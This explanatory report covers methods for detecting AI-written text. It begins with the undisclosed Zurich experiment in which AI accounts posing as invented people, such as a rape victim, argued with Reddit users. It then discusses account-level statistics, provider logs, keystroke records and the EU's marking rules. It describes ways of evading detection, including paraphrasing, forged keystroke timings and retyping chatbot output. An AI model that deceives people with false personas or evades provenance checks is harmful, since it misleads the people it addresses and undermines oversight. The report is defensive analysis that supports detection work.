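Sources differ on the number of comments. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) gives the moderators' figure of about 1,700, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the archive the moderators later released has 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The team told the forum that it had launched 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. The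 other 13 together continued to post about 10 to 15 comments a day.

The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April. In that announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) said it had filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter reviews, but replied that it had no power to block publication. Reddit banned all the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish. They also apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers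 used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

According to the draft, no user of the forum ever suggested that AI had written the comments. Reddit's systems did hide most of the accounts early on, but Lee said that the company had not known about the experiment, so the systems may have been responding to ordinary signs of spam.

Testing each comment separately would not have worked well, even though the comments were fairly long, with a median of 226 words. The forum received about 7,000 posts a day, and roughly 0.2% of them came from the experiment. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would have flagged about 70 human comments a day and at most 15 from the experiment. But the archive has an average of 46 comments per account, and a moderator could have tested each account's comments together.

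### How weak evidence adds up

In Janga and Zhan's test at 50 tokens, the detector Binoculars flagged about 4.9% of human passages and 21.6% of AI ones. At those rates, a single flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.4, but 100 comments should produce about 5 flags for a person and 22 for an AI. If the comments are independent, these counts have standard deviations of about 2 and 4, so they seldom overlap. The table shows what a moderator could expect from different cut-offs.

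| Comments tested | Flags needed | Human accounts flagged | AI accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.5% | 66% |
| 46 | 7 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 100 | 11 | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 15 | 0.01% | 96% |

If AI runs 1% of accounts, an account that reaches the cut-off of 11 has an even chance of being run by AI. At a cut-off of 15, the chance is 99%.

The exact number of flags also matters, because each flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 4.4 and each comment without a flag multiplies them by 0.82. An account with exactly 11 flags in 100 comments reaches the cut-off, but its likelihood ratio is about 0.4, so it is more likely to be a person's than it seemed before the test. The ratio is low because most AI accounts would have many more flags. Twelve flags give a ratio of 2.2, and 15 give about 340.

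### When the errors repeat

People have writing habits, so one person's comments aren't independent samples. If a detector mistakes someone's style for AI in one comment, it will probably make the same mistake in others.

Suppose the detector flags 2% of the comments by each of nine people in ten, and 31% of those by the tenth. The average is still 4.9%, but the tenth person gets about 31 flags in 100 comments, more than a typical AI account. Testing more comments makes the wrong verdict look more certain. The cut-off of 11 now catches 10% of human accounts instead of 1%. The share of flagged comments varies between people as much as it would if each account had only about six independent comments. Some people who write in a second language may be flagged unusually often, like the tenth person.

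A moderator could set the cut-off by counting flags on whole accounts that people are known to have written, which would keep false accusations at the promised rate. But in this example, a 1% rate would require a cut-off of about 38 flags, which almost no AI account would reach. Comparing an account with its own comments from before chatbots were common would work better, though a new account has no such comments.

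Mixed accounts cause the opposite error. If AI wrote a quarter of the 100 comments, the expected number of flags is about 9, and the account has only a 30% chance of reaching 11. If AI wrote half, the chance rises to about 80%, but the moderator still wouldn't know which half. On average, the detector would miss 39 of the 50 AI comments and flag two or three of the person's own.

### How many messages are enough

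Chakraborty and colleagues give a general formula for the number of texts. Let δ be the total variation distance between human and AI text for a single message. Let ε be the test's ranking accuracy, the chance that it scores a random AI collection as more machine-like than a random human one. For independent messages, the number needed is of the order of

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

If δ is 0.1, the best possible test of a single message ranks at most 59.5% of pairs correctly. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of messages needed. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how this number grows but can't be used to calculate it.

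Chakraborty and colleagues present this as the number of messages a test requires, but it is safer to treat it as enough and not always necessary, because some evidence adds up faster, especially rare events that one source almost never produces. In the "Paris" example, people gave a different answer 2% of the time and the AI 0.1% of the time. The inverse-square rule calls for thousands of answers, but 300 would work well. Over 300 such questions, a person would average six deviations and the AI fewer than one. A rule that flags accounts with at most one deviation would catch 96% of AIs and wrongly flag fewer than 2% of people.

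A second theorem allows for messages that depend on one another. It sorts them into groups, such as posts on the same topic, and adds a term that grows with the size of each group and the strength of the dependence within it. The groups must be independent of one another, but a personal style runs through everything someone writes, so all their messages belong to one group. The extra term then grows as fast as the number of messages, and if the dependence is strong, collecting more may never satisfy the formula. The theorem also compares the AI with a single human source, while a moderator faces a different writer behind each account.

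Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on news and encyclopedia passages. A simple classifier's ranking accuracy rose from 73% to 97% when it had two passages from the same source instead of one. The AI passages came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

### Tests on social media accounts

Trokhymovych and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which AI replies imitated real Reddit and Telegram users. Its 73,521 human messages came from 6,326 users in 36 channels. The researchers asked for replies about as long as the real ones. They also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the AI text unless the imitated user had a habit of typing them, so a detector couldn't rely on those clues.

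The table breaks down the percentage of pairs of single messages that Binoculars and the XLM-RoBERTa classifier ranked correctly.

| Messages | Trained classifier | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 92.0 | 61.5 |
| 50 to 150 characters | 97.6 | 67.1 |
| Over 150 characters | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Reddit | 98.0 | 65.5 |
| Telegram | 95.4 | 67.9 |
| Written by Gemma (8 billion parameters) | 97.8 | 72.7 |
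| Written by Qwen (235 billion parameters) | 96.1 | 60.7 |
| Model saw only a user profile | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Model also saw the user's earlier threads | 95.3 | 65.0 |

The larger model was harder to detect, as was a model that had seen how the user writes. Both results suggest that a determined operator with a current model would be harder to detect than these bots. The classifier scored slightly lower on Telegram than on Reddit, perhaps because Telegram messages tend to be shorter. Some of the "human" Telegram messages may also have come from bots, because the researchers collected them in 2025, while the Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier. The classifier ranked between 93% and 98% of pairs correctly in 16 of the 17 languages, but only 73% in Chinese.

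The researchers scored each account by averaging the scores of its messages. This helped most on Fox8-23, the collection of real AI-powered Twitter accounts on which the detectors had done badly when judging single messages. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier's ranking accuracy rose from 71.4% to 97.2%. A similar classifier based on mBERT, another multilingual model, rose from 72.0% to 98.9%, and reached about 97% with 20 messages per account.

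Averaging helped Binoculars much less, raising it from 66.5% to 75.4% on the researchers' own data. The dataset has about 12 human messages per user, and averaging that many should have raised Binoculars to roughly 90% if its errors were independent. The shortfall is consistent with Binoculars repeatedly misclassifying the same people's messages, though users with very few messages may account for part of it.

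Even the best of these figures wouldn't justify automatic bans. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against such bans and want a person to review any penalty.

### What an account does

Before chatbots, researchers identified bots largely by their behaviour. Many bots posted very often or at regular intervals, or had unusual patterns of connections with other accounts. Botometer, a widely used tool, combined such signals with profile details and the content of posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues consider these methods ineffective against sophisticated bots that use AI. Platforms also now give outsiders less of the data that the methods depend on.

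The Zurich accounts might still have stood out to someone who compared their histories. Their software always waited at least 10 minutes before posting, and most delays were probably close to 15. One such delay looks natural, but hundreds of comments from 13 accounts without a single quick reply would look odd. The 1,532 comments in the archive are also spread over 1,515 threads, so an account almost never commented twice in the same discussion, even though the forum exists for debate.

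The accounts' claims about themselves were another clue. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience, or about 20 claims per account. The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In the procedure described in the draft, the models received the post and sometimes details about its author, but not the account's earlier statements about itself. A moderator who read one account's comments together could have checked whether all of its claims could be true of one person.

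The accounts also resembled one another. Half of all comments had between 200 and 256 words, 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster, and 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws or research. Jaidka and Ahmed found that human counter-arguments on the forum relied more on personal experience. Similar habits across supposedly unrelated accounts suggest a common operator. It is hard to say how strong this evidence would have been, because its likelihood ratio depends on how many human members also comment once and leave, or always write about 230 words.

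Leftover chatbot phrases can be much stronger evidence, and they work even in a post of ten words. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer built the Fox8-23 collection by searching Twitter for accounts whose posts revealed that a language model had written them, for instance by including a refusal that began "as an AI language model". They found a network of 1,140 accounts that replied to and reposted one another. A person might quote such a phrase as a joke, but an account that posts a chatbot's refusal in the middle of an ordinary conversation has probably pasted it by mistake.

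Such mistakes are rare, so they are likely to appear only across many messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues found traces of the prompt in about 0.2% of their AI messages and removed them. At that rate, an account with 100 AI messages has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a network with 1,500 has a 95% chance. An operator can avoid these mistakes by reading every message before posting, and the Zurich researchers did read every comment.

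Timing across accounts can also reveal coordination. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) studied bursts of more than 20 unverified reviews of one company in a single day, with verified reviews as a comparison group. It interprets the bursts as AI-generated activity that got past the platform's filters. But a burst is better evidence of coordination than of AI, since a company can also pay people to write that many reviews in a day.

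### Estimating the AI share of a large pool

A platform may want to know what share of its text is written by AI, without judging individual accounts. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed a method that estimates this share from word frequencies and applied it to peer reviews, the reports researchers write on one another's papers. In reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, a sentence in 2024 was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

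The method starts with reviews from before ChatGPT and a second set that a model wrote about the same kind of papers. For each adjective, it measures the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain the word. Multiplying these shares together (or their complements, for absent words) gives each new sentence x a probability P(x) if a person wrote it and Q(x) if an AI did. The pool is assumed to be a mixture with an unknown AI share α, and the estimate is the α that maximises the sum over all sentences of

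log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x))

As an example with a single word, suppose "commendable" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 2% of AI sentences and 0.48% of the sentences in the pool. The AI share is then (0.48 − 0.1) / (2 − 0.1), or 20%. Daniotti and colleagues applied the same correction to code, using a detector instead of a word.

On test pools with a known AI share, the estimates for ICLR reviews were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share. Liang and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews and 16.9% of those for EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Asking ChatGPT only to correct grammar barely changed the estimate. Asking it to expand a reviewer's outline into full sentences raised it, so some of the sentences counted may express the reviewers' own points.

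The same example shows why the method can't identify individuals. A sentence with "commendable" has an 83% chance of being AI-written, but fewer than one sentence in 200 contains the word. For the rest, the probability is just under 20%, almost exactly the pool's average. Using hundreds of adjectives helps, but many short sentences contain none of them. When applied to a single sentence, the formula always gives an estimated share of either 0% or 100%, depending on whether P or Q is larger, however small the difference. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) fits the mixture to individual scientific abstracts, each with only a few sentences. Scores like these can reveal a trend across thousands of papers, but they would be poor evidence against one author.

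The estimate also depends on the human texts chosen for comparison. If the people in the pool had always used "commendable" in 0.2% of their sentences, the AI share in the example would be 16% instead of 20%. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) checks for this problem in scientific publications by calculating each share twice, once with a common human baseline and once with a baseline from the same country and field.

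Recent studies of social media have mostly used detectors. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found that AI wrote up to 9% of the comments tested in some communities in some months, often from a small fraction of users. Discussion forums, the category that includes r/changemyview, had the lowest shares. But they tested only comments of at least 250 tokens, because detection was less reliable on shorter ones. That left 9 million of the original 38 million comments, so their estimate excludes most of what people post on Reddit.

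*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that machine-written comments did not increase faster in communities where people seek information than in control communities. The estimated difference was −5.7%, with a confidence interval from −11.2% to −0.7%, and it was almost zero with a second detector. Because the study compared the two groups with each other, AI use could have risen equally in both. The first detector was also reliable only for comments written by GPT-4o.

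*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) used EditLens, a detector that scores how heavily a text relies on AI, to compare recent LinkedIn posts with posts from 2012 to 2022. The recent posts scored 0.91 standard deviations higher on average, which is a large difference. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random recent post would outscore a random old one only about 74% of the time. The change is therefore clear across thousands of posts, but a single post's score is weak evidence of who wrote it.

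## A disputed exam answer: provider logs and writing records

An online biology exam asks students to explain, in one paragraph, why bread dough rises. A student submits this answer, and the teacher suspects that it came from a chatbot:

> Yeast feeds on the sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. Gluten, a stretchy network of proteins, traps the gas, so the dough swells. In the oven the bubbles expand further until the heat kills the yeast and sets the gluten around them.

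The answer has 45 words, or about 250 characters. Every correct answer has to mention much the same things, so a detector that uses only the wording would give weak evidence at best. Better evidence may exist outside the text, since the chatbot's provider may have stored its outputs and the exam software may have recorded the student's typing.

### Looking up an answer in a provider's log

The simplest lookup searches the stored outputs for the answer's exact words. It finds an answer that the student copied unchanged, but it fails if the student replaces "gives off" with "releases". Similarity lookup finds the stored output closest to the answer and reports a match if the two are close enough.

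*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed similarity lookup because rewording defeated the detectors of the time. The paper's paraphrasing model, DIPPER, cut one detector's success on GPT-2 text from 70.3% to 4.6%. But rewording mostly preserves meaning, so a provider can still compare two texts by meaning.

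They tried two ways of doing this. One converts each text into a vector that represents its meaning and measures the angle between the vectors. The other, which worked better, is BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight.

Krishna and colleagues ran their largest tests on two databases of 15 million outputs each, one in the style of books and the other in the style of Wikipedia. All the outputs were at least 50 tokens long. With the threshold set so that 1% of human texts would match, the lookup found 97.3% of DIPPER's paraphrases in the book database and 80.4% in the Wikipedia one. Unchanged outputs always matched because they were already in the database.

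Short queries did much worse. In a database of two million outputs, BM25 found fewer than 25% of the paraphrases when given only their first 20 words. The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 words, so the bread answer is just long enough to be worth looking up. But Krishna and colleagues warn that lookup may be hard or impossible for very short outputs and for tasks that allow few answers.

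Later work found other weaknesses. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can cut lookup accuracy by 75%. It adds that nobody knows whether the matching failed or the text had lost its original meaning. *SEFD* (2024), which uses the same kind of lookup as part of a broader detection method, calls its need for a very large store of outputs a significant limitation. A small store misses too many AI texts, but a large one creates a different problem.

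### How false matches grow

A match is worth only as much as the text is unlikely to be in the log by coincidence. Suppose that a fraction q of a provider's outputs would match the student's answer even if the student wrote it alone. With N independent outputs in the log, the chance of at least one coincidental match is

1 − (1 − q)^N, or approximately 1 − e^(−Nq)

While Nq is small, this chance grows in proportion to the size of the log. Krishna and colleagues suggested five million queries a day as a conservative figure for a popular chatbot in 2023, which comes to about 1.8 billion outputs a year. The table shows how many coincidental matches to expect at that rate for several assumed values of q.

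| Text | Share of outputs that match | Matches in a year's log | Matches in a two-hour log |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 in a million | 1,800 | 0.4 |
| A common textbook definition | 1 in a billion | 1.8 | 0.0004 |
| An odd 40-word sentence | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000002 | almost none |

If the student copied an unchanged answer from this provider's model, a match is certain. The likelihood ratio of a match is therefore 1 divided by the chance of a coincidental one. For "Paris" in the year's log, that is 1, so the match is worthless. For the textbook definition it is 1.2, and for the odd sentence it is about 500,000. (No real match deserves that much confidence, because clerical mistakes and innocent explanations are far more common than one in 500,000.)

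The bread answer is somewhere in between. Suppose one output in a million explains why dough rises, and the answer has 55 tokens with half a bit of entropy each. The topic then contributes about 20 bits and the wording about 27. The chance of finding an exact match in a year's log by coincidence would be roughly 1 in 100,000, and doubling the size of the log would double that chance.

A similarity match is much weaker evidence, because any output close to the answer counts. Thousands of explanations of rising dough mention yeast, carbon dioxide and gluten in that order. The 1% false-positive rate in the experiments came from human texts on many subjects, and it could be far higher for honest answers to this one question.

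Krishna and colleagues suggest letting teachers limit the search to the period of the assignment. For the textbook definition, a two-hour window cuts the expected number of coincidental matches from 1.8 to 0.0004. During an exam, however, many other students may be asking the same chatbot the same question, and the window keeps the chatbot's replies to them, which are the outputs most likely to resemble an honest answer.

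A search limited to the student's own account would avoid this problem. If the chatbot answered "Paris" on that account one minute before the student submitted the same answer, the match would be strong evidence even though the answer is only one word long.

### Innocent matches and missing ones

Even an exact match can have an innocent explanation, because models sometimes reproduce human writing from their training data and the student may have memorised the same textbook passage. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers also search the training data to recognise such cases.

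A match can also occur because someone entered the student's own text into the chatbot. If the student wrote the paragraph while revising for the exam and asked the chatbot to correct it, the reply would repeat nearly every word. The teacher could also cause a match by pasting the submitted answer into the chatbot and asking for an opinion. A timestamp would rule out the teacher's query, but only the prompt would show that the student had written the paragraph first.

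A missing match is weak evidence of innocence. One provider can't search another's log, and a model running on the student's own computer may not send its outputs to any central log. Suppose half of the students who copy from AI use the provider that the teacher asks, and the lookup finds 90% of their answers, or 45% of all copied answers. If 1% of honest answers also match, then 55% of copied answers and 99% of honest ones have no match. A missing match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.56, which lowers a 50% suspicion only to 36%.

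A provider may also delete its logs before a student appeals. Krishna and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days even when users opted out of having their history saved. If a provider deleted its records after 30 days, neither the student nor the school could use them in an appeal two months later.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 would take up 5 terabytes, about as much as a portable hard disk holds, and that a laptop could search them in 130 seconds.

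Privacy is harder to protect, because anyone who can query the log can test whether a private sentence appears in someone else's conversation. Krishna and colleagues therefore propose limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, restricting the number of queries, and answering only yes or no. But a "yes" alone would be unfair to the student, since it could mean one matching output or 1,800. A provider could report how many outputs match, when they were generated, and how closely they resemble the student's answer without revealing anyone's conversation.

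### What providers may keep and who can see it

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules on marking AI output, makes logging optional for providers. It suggests that direct logging may suit text, but does not consider it sufficient without other methods.

A provider that signs the Code and chooses to log must store only output data, for a limited period, and delete it securely once it has served its purpose. Users must be able to see the logging policy and control what the provider logs and how long it keeps the data. Under the Code, the measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts.

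These rules protect users, but they weaken the log as evidence in the bread case. Without the prompt, a teacher can't tell whether the chatbot composed the answer or corrected it. A student who planned to cheat might also use the privacy controls to keep the answer out of the log. Krishna and colleagues argued that detecting AI text could justify temporarily overriding deletion requests under EU data protection law, whereas the Code gives users more control.

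Criminal investigators can obtain records that a teacher can't. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a US search warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over data about a ChatGPT user. Homeland Security investigators in a child-abuse case had learned some of the suspect's prompts during an undercover chat and wanted the records of the account behind them. They were using a known text to find an unknown user, much as someone searching for the bread answer would.

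A school has no comparable power. It can ask the student to show their chat history, and a conversation from the time of the exam that contains the answer would be strong evidence. An empty history would prove little, because the student could have deleted the conversation or used another account.

### What a writing record contains

Writing software can keep three main kinds of record. A version history stores earlier states of a document. A paste record shows that a block of text was added all at once. A keystroke log records when the writer pressed and released each key, and often where the cursor was.

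Some products combine these records. According to *Who Asked for This?* (2026), Grammarly Authorship separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text within the applications it supports, and can replay the writing process. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing platform that logs activity and issues certificates of how a text was written. The platform aims to check whether a document's history matches the author's account of who wrote it and with which tools.

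For the bread answer, a paste record would show all 250 characters arriving at once. They could have come from a chatbot, the student's notes, or a word processor where the student prefers to write. The record is strong evidence that the student did not compose the paragraph in the exam form, but much weaker evidence that AI wrote it. If the exam rules forbid pasting, the record may prove that the student broke them, but not who wrote the answer.

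A version history may show very little about such a short text. At two characters a second, the student could type the whole answer in about two minutes. If the software saves a version every few minutes, the answer might be absent from one version and complete in the next, whether the student typed it or pasted it.

Keystroke logs are more detailed, but a student can only produce one if the exam software was recording while they wrote. Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* that logs can't be extracted from a finished document. Thibault works for Cursive Technology, whose tools collect such data.

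### Telling composing from copying

A student can avoid leaving a paste record by reading the chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it in. Keystroke timing may still reveal the copying, because people pause and revise more when they compose a text than when they copy one.

*Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with paid online workers. The researchers chose 500 good essays that participants had composed before ChatGPT's release, then had other workers retype them. The essays averaged 365 words. The table gives some of the average differences between composing and retyping.

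| Per essay | Composed | Retyped |
|---|---|---|
| Average pause, counting those over 0.2 seconds | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Pauses within words | 409 | 765 |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of all text typed | 82% | 95% |

Copiers paused more often within words, perhaps because they could remember only a little of the original at a time and had to look back at it. A classifier trained on 65 such measurements misclassified three of 300 test essays. Crossley and colleagues describe two of these as honest essays by writers who made almost no insertions and few deletions. Two false accusations among 150 honest essays would be a rate of 1.3%, but with so few essays the true rate could be nearly 5%.

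Paraphrasing is harder to detect than copying because the student is still choosing words. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, had 69 students write answers of 100 to 120 words in three ways: on their own, by paraphrasing ChatGPT, and by copying it word for word. When tested on students who were not in its training data, the best classifier recognised 100% of the copied work, 95% of the honest work and 83% of the paraphrased work.

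These results are less relevant to a single answer than they seem, because the classifier pooled six answers that each student had written by the same method and so judged 600 words or more at a time. Accuracy also depended on the questions, falling below 72% when Roh and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, or the reverse. Classifiers that used longer pauses and revisions instead of the timing of individual keys were still 81% to 87% accurate.

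Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, found much higher rates of false accusation. In one of their datasets, 34 students copied ChatGPT's answers, and in another, 90 students paraphrased them. They tested two classifiers based on typing and text measurements. In the copying data, the classifiers caught about 96% of the AI-assisted work and wrongly flagged 12% to 14% of the honest work. In the paraphrasing data, they caught about 84% and wrongly flagged 26% to 27%. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7 or 8 for copying and about 3 for paraphrasing.

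The classifiers also transferred poorly to new data. When Mehta and colleagues trained a classifier on two older collections of typing data and tested it on their own students, it missed 95% of the AI-assisted work. A school that bought such a detector would need to test it on its own exams before relying on it.

### Answers of a few sentences

None of these experiments tested the typing of a single 45-word answer. Mehta and colleagues gave their measurement-based classifiers 1,000 keystrokes at a time, about four times as many as the bread answer requires. Shorter texts contain fewer of the events that distinguish composing from copying. At the average rates in the essay experiment, someone composing 45 words would make about four insertions, and someone retyping them would make one or none. But insertions varied so much between writers that many honest students would make none in a single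 paragraph.

The closest result comes from a 2019 study by Conijn, Roeser and van Zaanen, as summarised by Crossley and colleagues. In the study, 36 people wrote 416 emails and made 338 copies of a fable, each text about 650 characters long. A classifier told the emails from the copies with 78% accuracy. If it was equally accurate on both, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 3.5, enough to raise a 10% suspicion to 28%. Every copied text was the same fable, which may have made the task easier, and the bread answer is less than half as long as the texts in the study.

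Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, also asked for fairly short answers, with a minimum of 300 characters. Their detector wrongly flagged 28% of honest work in that collection. When they added two older collections and tested the detector on people who were not in its training data, it wrongly flagged about 40% of honest work and caught only about 60% of assisted work. A flag with those error rates has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it would raise a 10% suspicion to 14%.

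A school could learn more from keystroke records by comparing the disputed answer with the student's other answers in the same exam. If the student paused and edited while writing the others but typed the disputed one in a single even run, the contrast would be more informative than the keystrokes for that answer alone. There might still be an innocent explanation, such as the student having studied the topic the night before.

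### Whom the records misjudge

Keystroke classifiers detect copying, so they can flag people who retype their own words. In one of the older collections that Mehta and colleagues used, the examples of "assisted" writing came from people retyping texts they had written themselves. One classifier labelled 90% of this retyping as assisted. That was correct under the study's rules, but in the bread case the same label would be a false accusation if the student had drafted the answer on paper and then typed it in.

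*Detecting Academic Misconduct Using Learning Analytics* (2019) reports an experiment with 62 university students that compared free writing with the transcription of other people's texts and of the students' own.

A simple recorder may misclassify text from dictation or assistive tools as pasted. A student who dictates the paragraph may produce whole phrases with hardly any keystrokes, and word prediction can complete a word after two letters. In their paraphrasing experiment, Mehta and colleagues had students turn off autocorrect, grammar tools and browser extensions, so the error rates don't apply to students who depend on such tools. A fair exam would need another way to check these students' work.

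Cheats can also fake a writing record. Mehta and colleagues used samples of a student's real typing to generate artificial keystroke timings for AI text. Between 93% and 97% of the forgeries got past the measurement-based classifiers. After retraining on examples of the forgeries, the classifiers caught all of them, but a different forgery method might still succeed. A student with no technical skill could type more slowly and add a few corrections.

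Recording every keystroke is also a form of surveillance. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which the typing rhythm of 100 keystrokes was enough to identify one person among 1,000. Roh and colleagues describe a programming course that required students to submit keystroke logs. The students reported less temptation to plagiarise, and plagiarism fell slightly. Most viewed the system favourably, but some felt more anxious or worried about their privacy.

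Many honest writers will have no record. Someone who types a paragraph straight into an exam form has no reason to keep a draft, and the form may save only the final text. In that case a missing record is equally likely whether or not the student cheated, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A missing record becomes evidence only if the school told students to keep one, gave them a working way to do so, and can rule out a technical failure.

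### What each record would prove

The table sets out what the teacher could conclude about the bread answer from each record alone.

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match in a general log | The model probably gave this wording to someone | Whether that person was the student |
| Exact match in the student's account during the exam | The student probably received the wording from the model | Whether the student wrote it first and asked for corrections |
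| Paste record | The text came from outside the exam form | Whether the source was a chatbot or the student's notes |
| Even typing with few changes | The student may have copied the text | Who wrote the original, and whether the student is just fluent |
| Pauses, false starts and revisions | The student probably chose the words while typing | Whether the ideas came from a chatbot |
| No match or no writing record | Very little | Almost everything |

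The records are strongest together, because the provider's log can show where the wording came from and the exam form can show how it reached the exam. Suppose the log showed that the student's account received the paragraph at 10:15, and the form recorded a paste of the same words at 10:16. That would make a very strong case, even for a much shorter answer. If the log also held a prompt with the student's own draft, it would support a different finding, that the student had used AI for editing.

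Weaker records need more care when they are combined. Suppose a similar text in the general log has a likelihood ratio of 10, and an even typing pattern has one of 3.5. If the two were independent, their ratios would multiply to 35 and raise a 5% suspicion to 65%. But a student who had memorised a textbook explanation might produce both, since the chatbot could have been trained on the same passage and the student could type it without stopping to think. Multiplying the ratios would then overstate the evidence against the student, because both records would have the same innocent explanation.

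A detailed record of how the student wrote the answer could also outweigh a match in the general log. If the record shows that the student first wrote that yeast "breathes out" carbon dioxide, deleted it, and added the sentence about gluten later, the match is more likely to be a coincidence. If the exam form saved only the finished paragraph and no provider will search its log, the teacher has only the 45 words, which are not good grounds for an accusation.

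## The European Union's 200-token line

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies to mark the text their AI systems generate and requires some users to label it. But companies that follow the EU's code of practice don't have to watermark a text shorter than 200 tokens, and the disputed bread answer has only about 55. The student doesn't have to label it either, because the Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published in its *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), give students who write their homework with AI as an example of such activity.

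### The duties in Article 50

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally and under its own authority. A forum or social network that only hosts other people's posts is neither, though the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels.

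Providers must design chatbots so that people know, by the start of the conversation, that they are dealing with an AI. One clear notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as companion apps or financial advice. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a watermark or a vague name such as "assistant". A provider can leave out the notice only if it is obvious, with almost no room for doubt, that the chatbot is an AI. The same duty covers AI bots on social networks.

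Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and make sure people can check for the mark. Their methods have to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty doesn't apply to standard editing, such as grammar correction, or to changes that leave the meaning intact. The Commission puts AI translation in this group, so a company doesn't have to mark an English translation of a comment someone wrote in Turkish, even though the model chose every English word. Summaries and substantial paraphrases do need a mark.

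Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. They can leave out the label if someone has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and review by another AI doesn't count. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find. If an AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies.

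(Article 50 also has rules on deepfakes and on systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric data, which don't concern short text.)

### From an open question to a number

Article 50 sets no minimum length for marked text. The details come from a voluntary code of practice, which two working groups drafted under Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann. The first draft, in December 2025, left open how to treat short text and source code. The second followed on 5 March 2026, and the Commission published draft guidelines for consultation on 8 May, according to the law firm Covington. The Commission published the final Code on 10 June and announced it in the press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

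The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* exempts "very short text" from watermarking. It defines this as text too short, in many cases, for a watermark to work with even basic reliability, and limits the exemption to texts of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The drafters expected the threshold to fall as methods improve, but the definition sets no review date and no test that a new method would have to pass.

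The 200-token line is consistent with the evidence on watermarks, although reliability declines gradually as texts get shorter. A Gumbel-max detector had roughly an even chance of detecting the 200-token reply described earlier, and Meta's TextSeal detected nearly two-thirds of somewhat shorter answers. The Code doesn't specify what detection rate counts as basic reliability. It also doesn't define a token, and models divide text differently, so the same paragraph could have 190 tokens for one provider and 210 for another. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so texts in those languages reach 200 tokens sooner.

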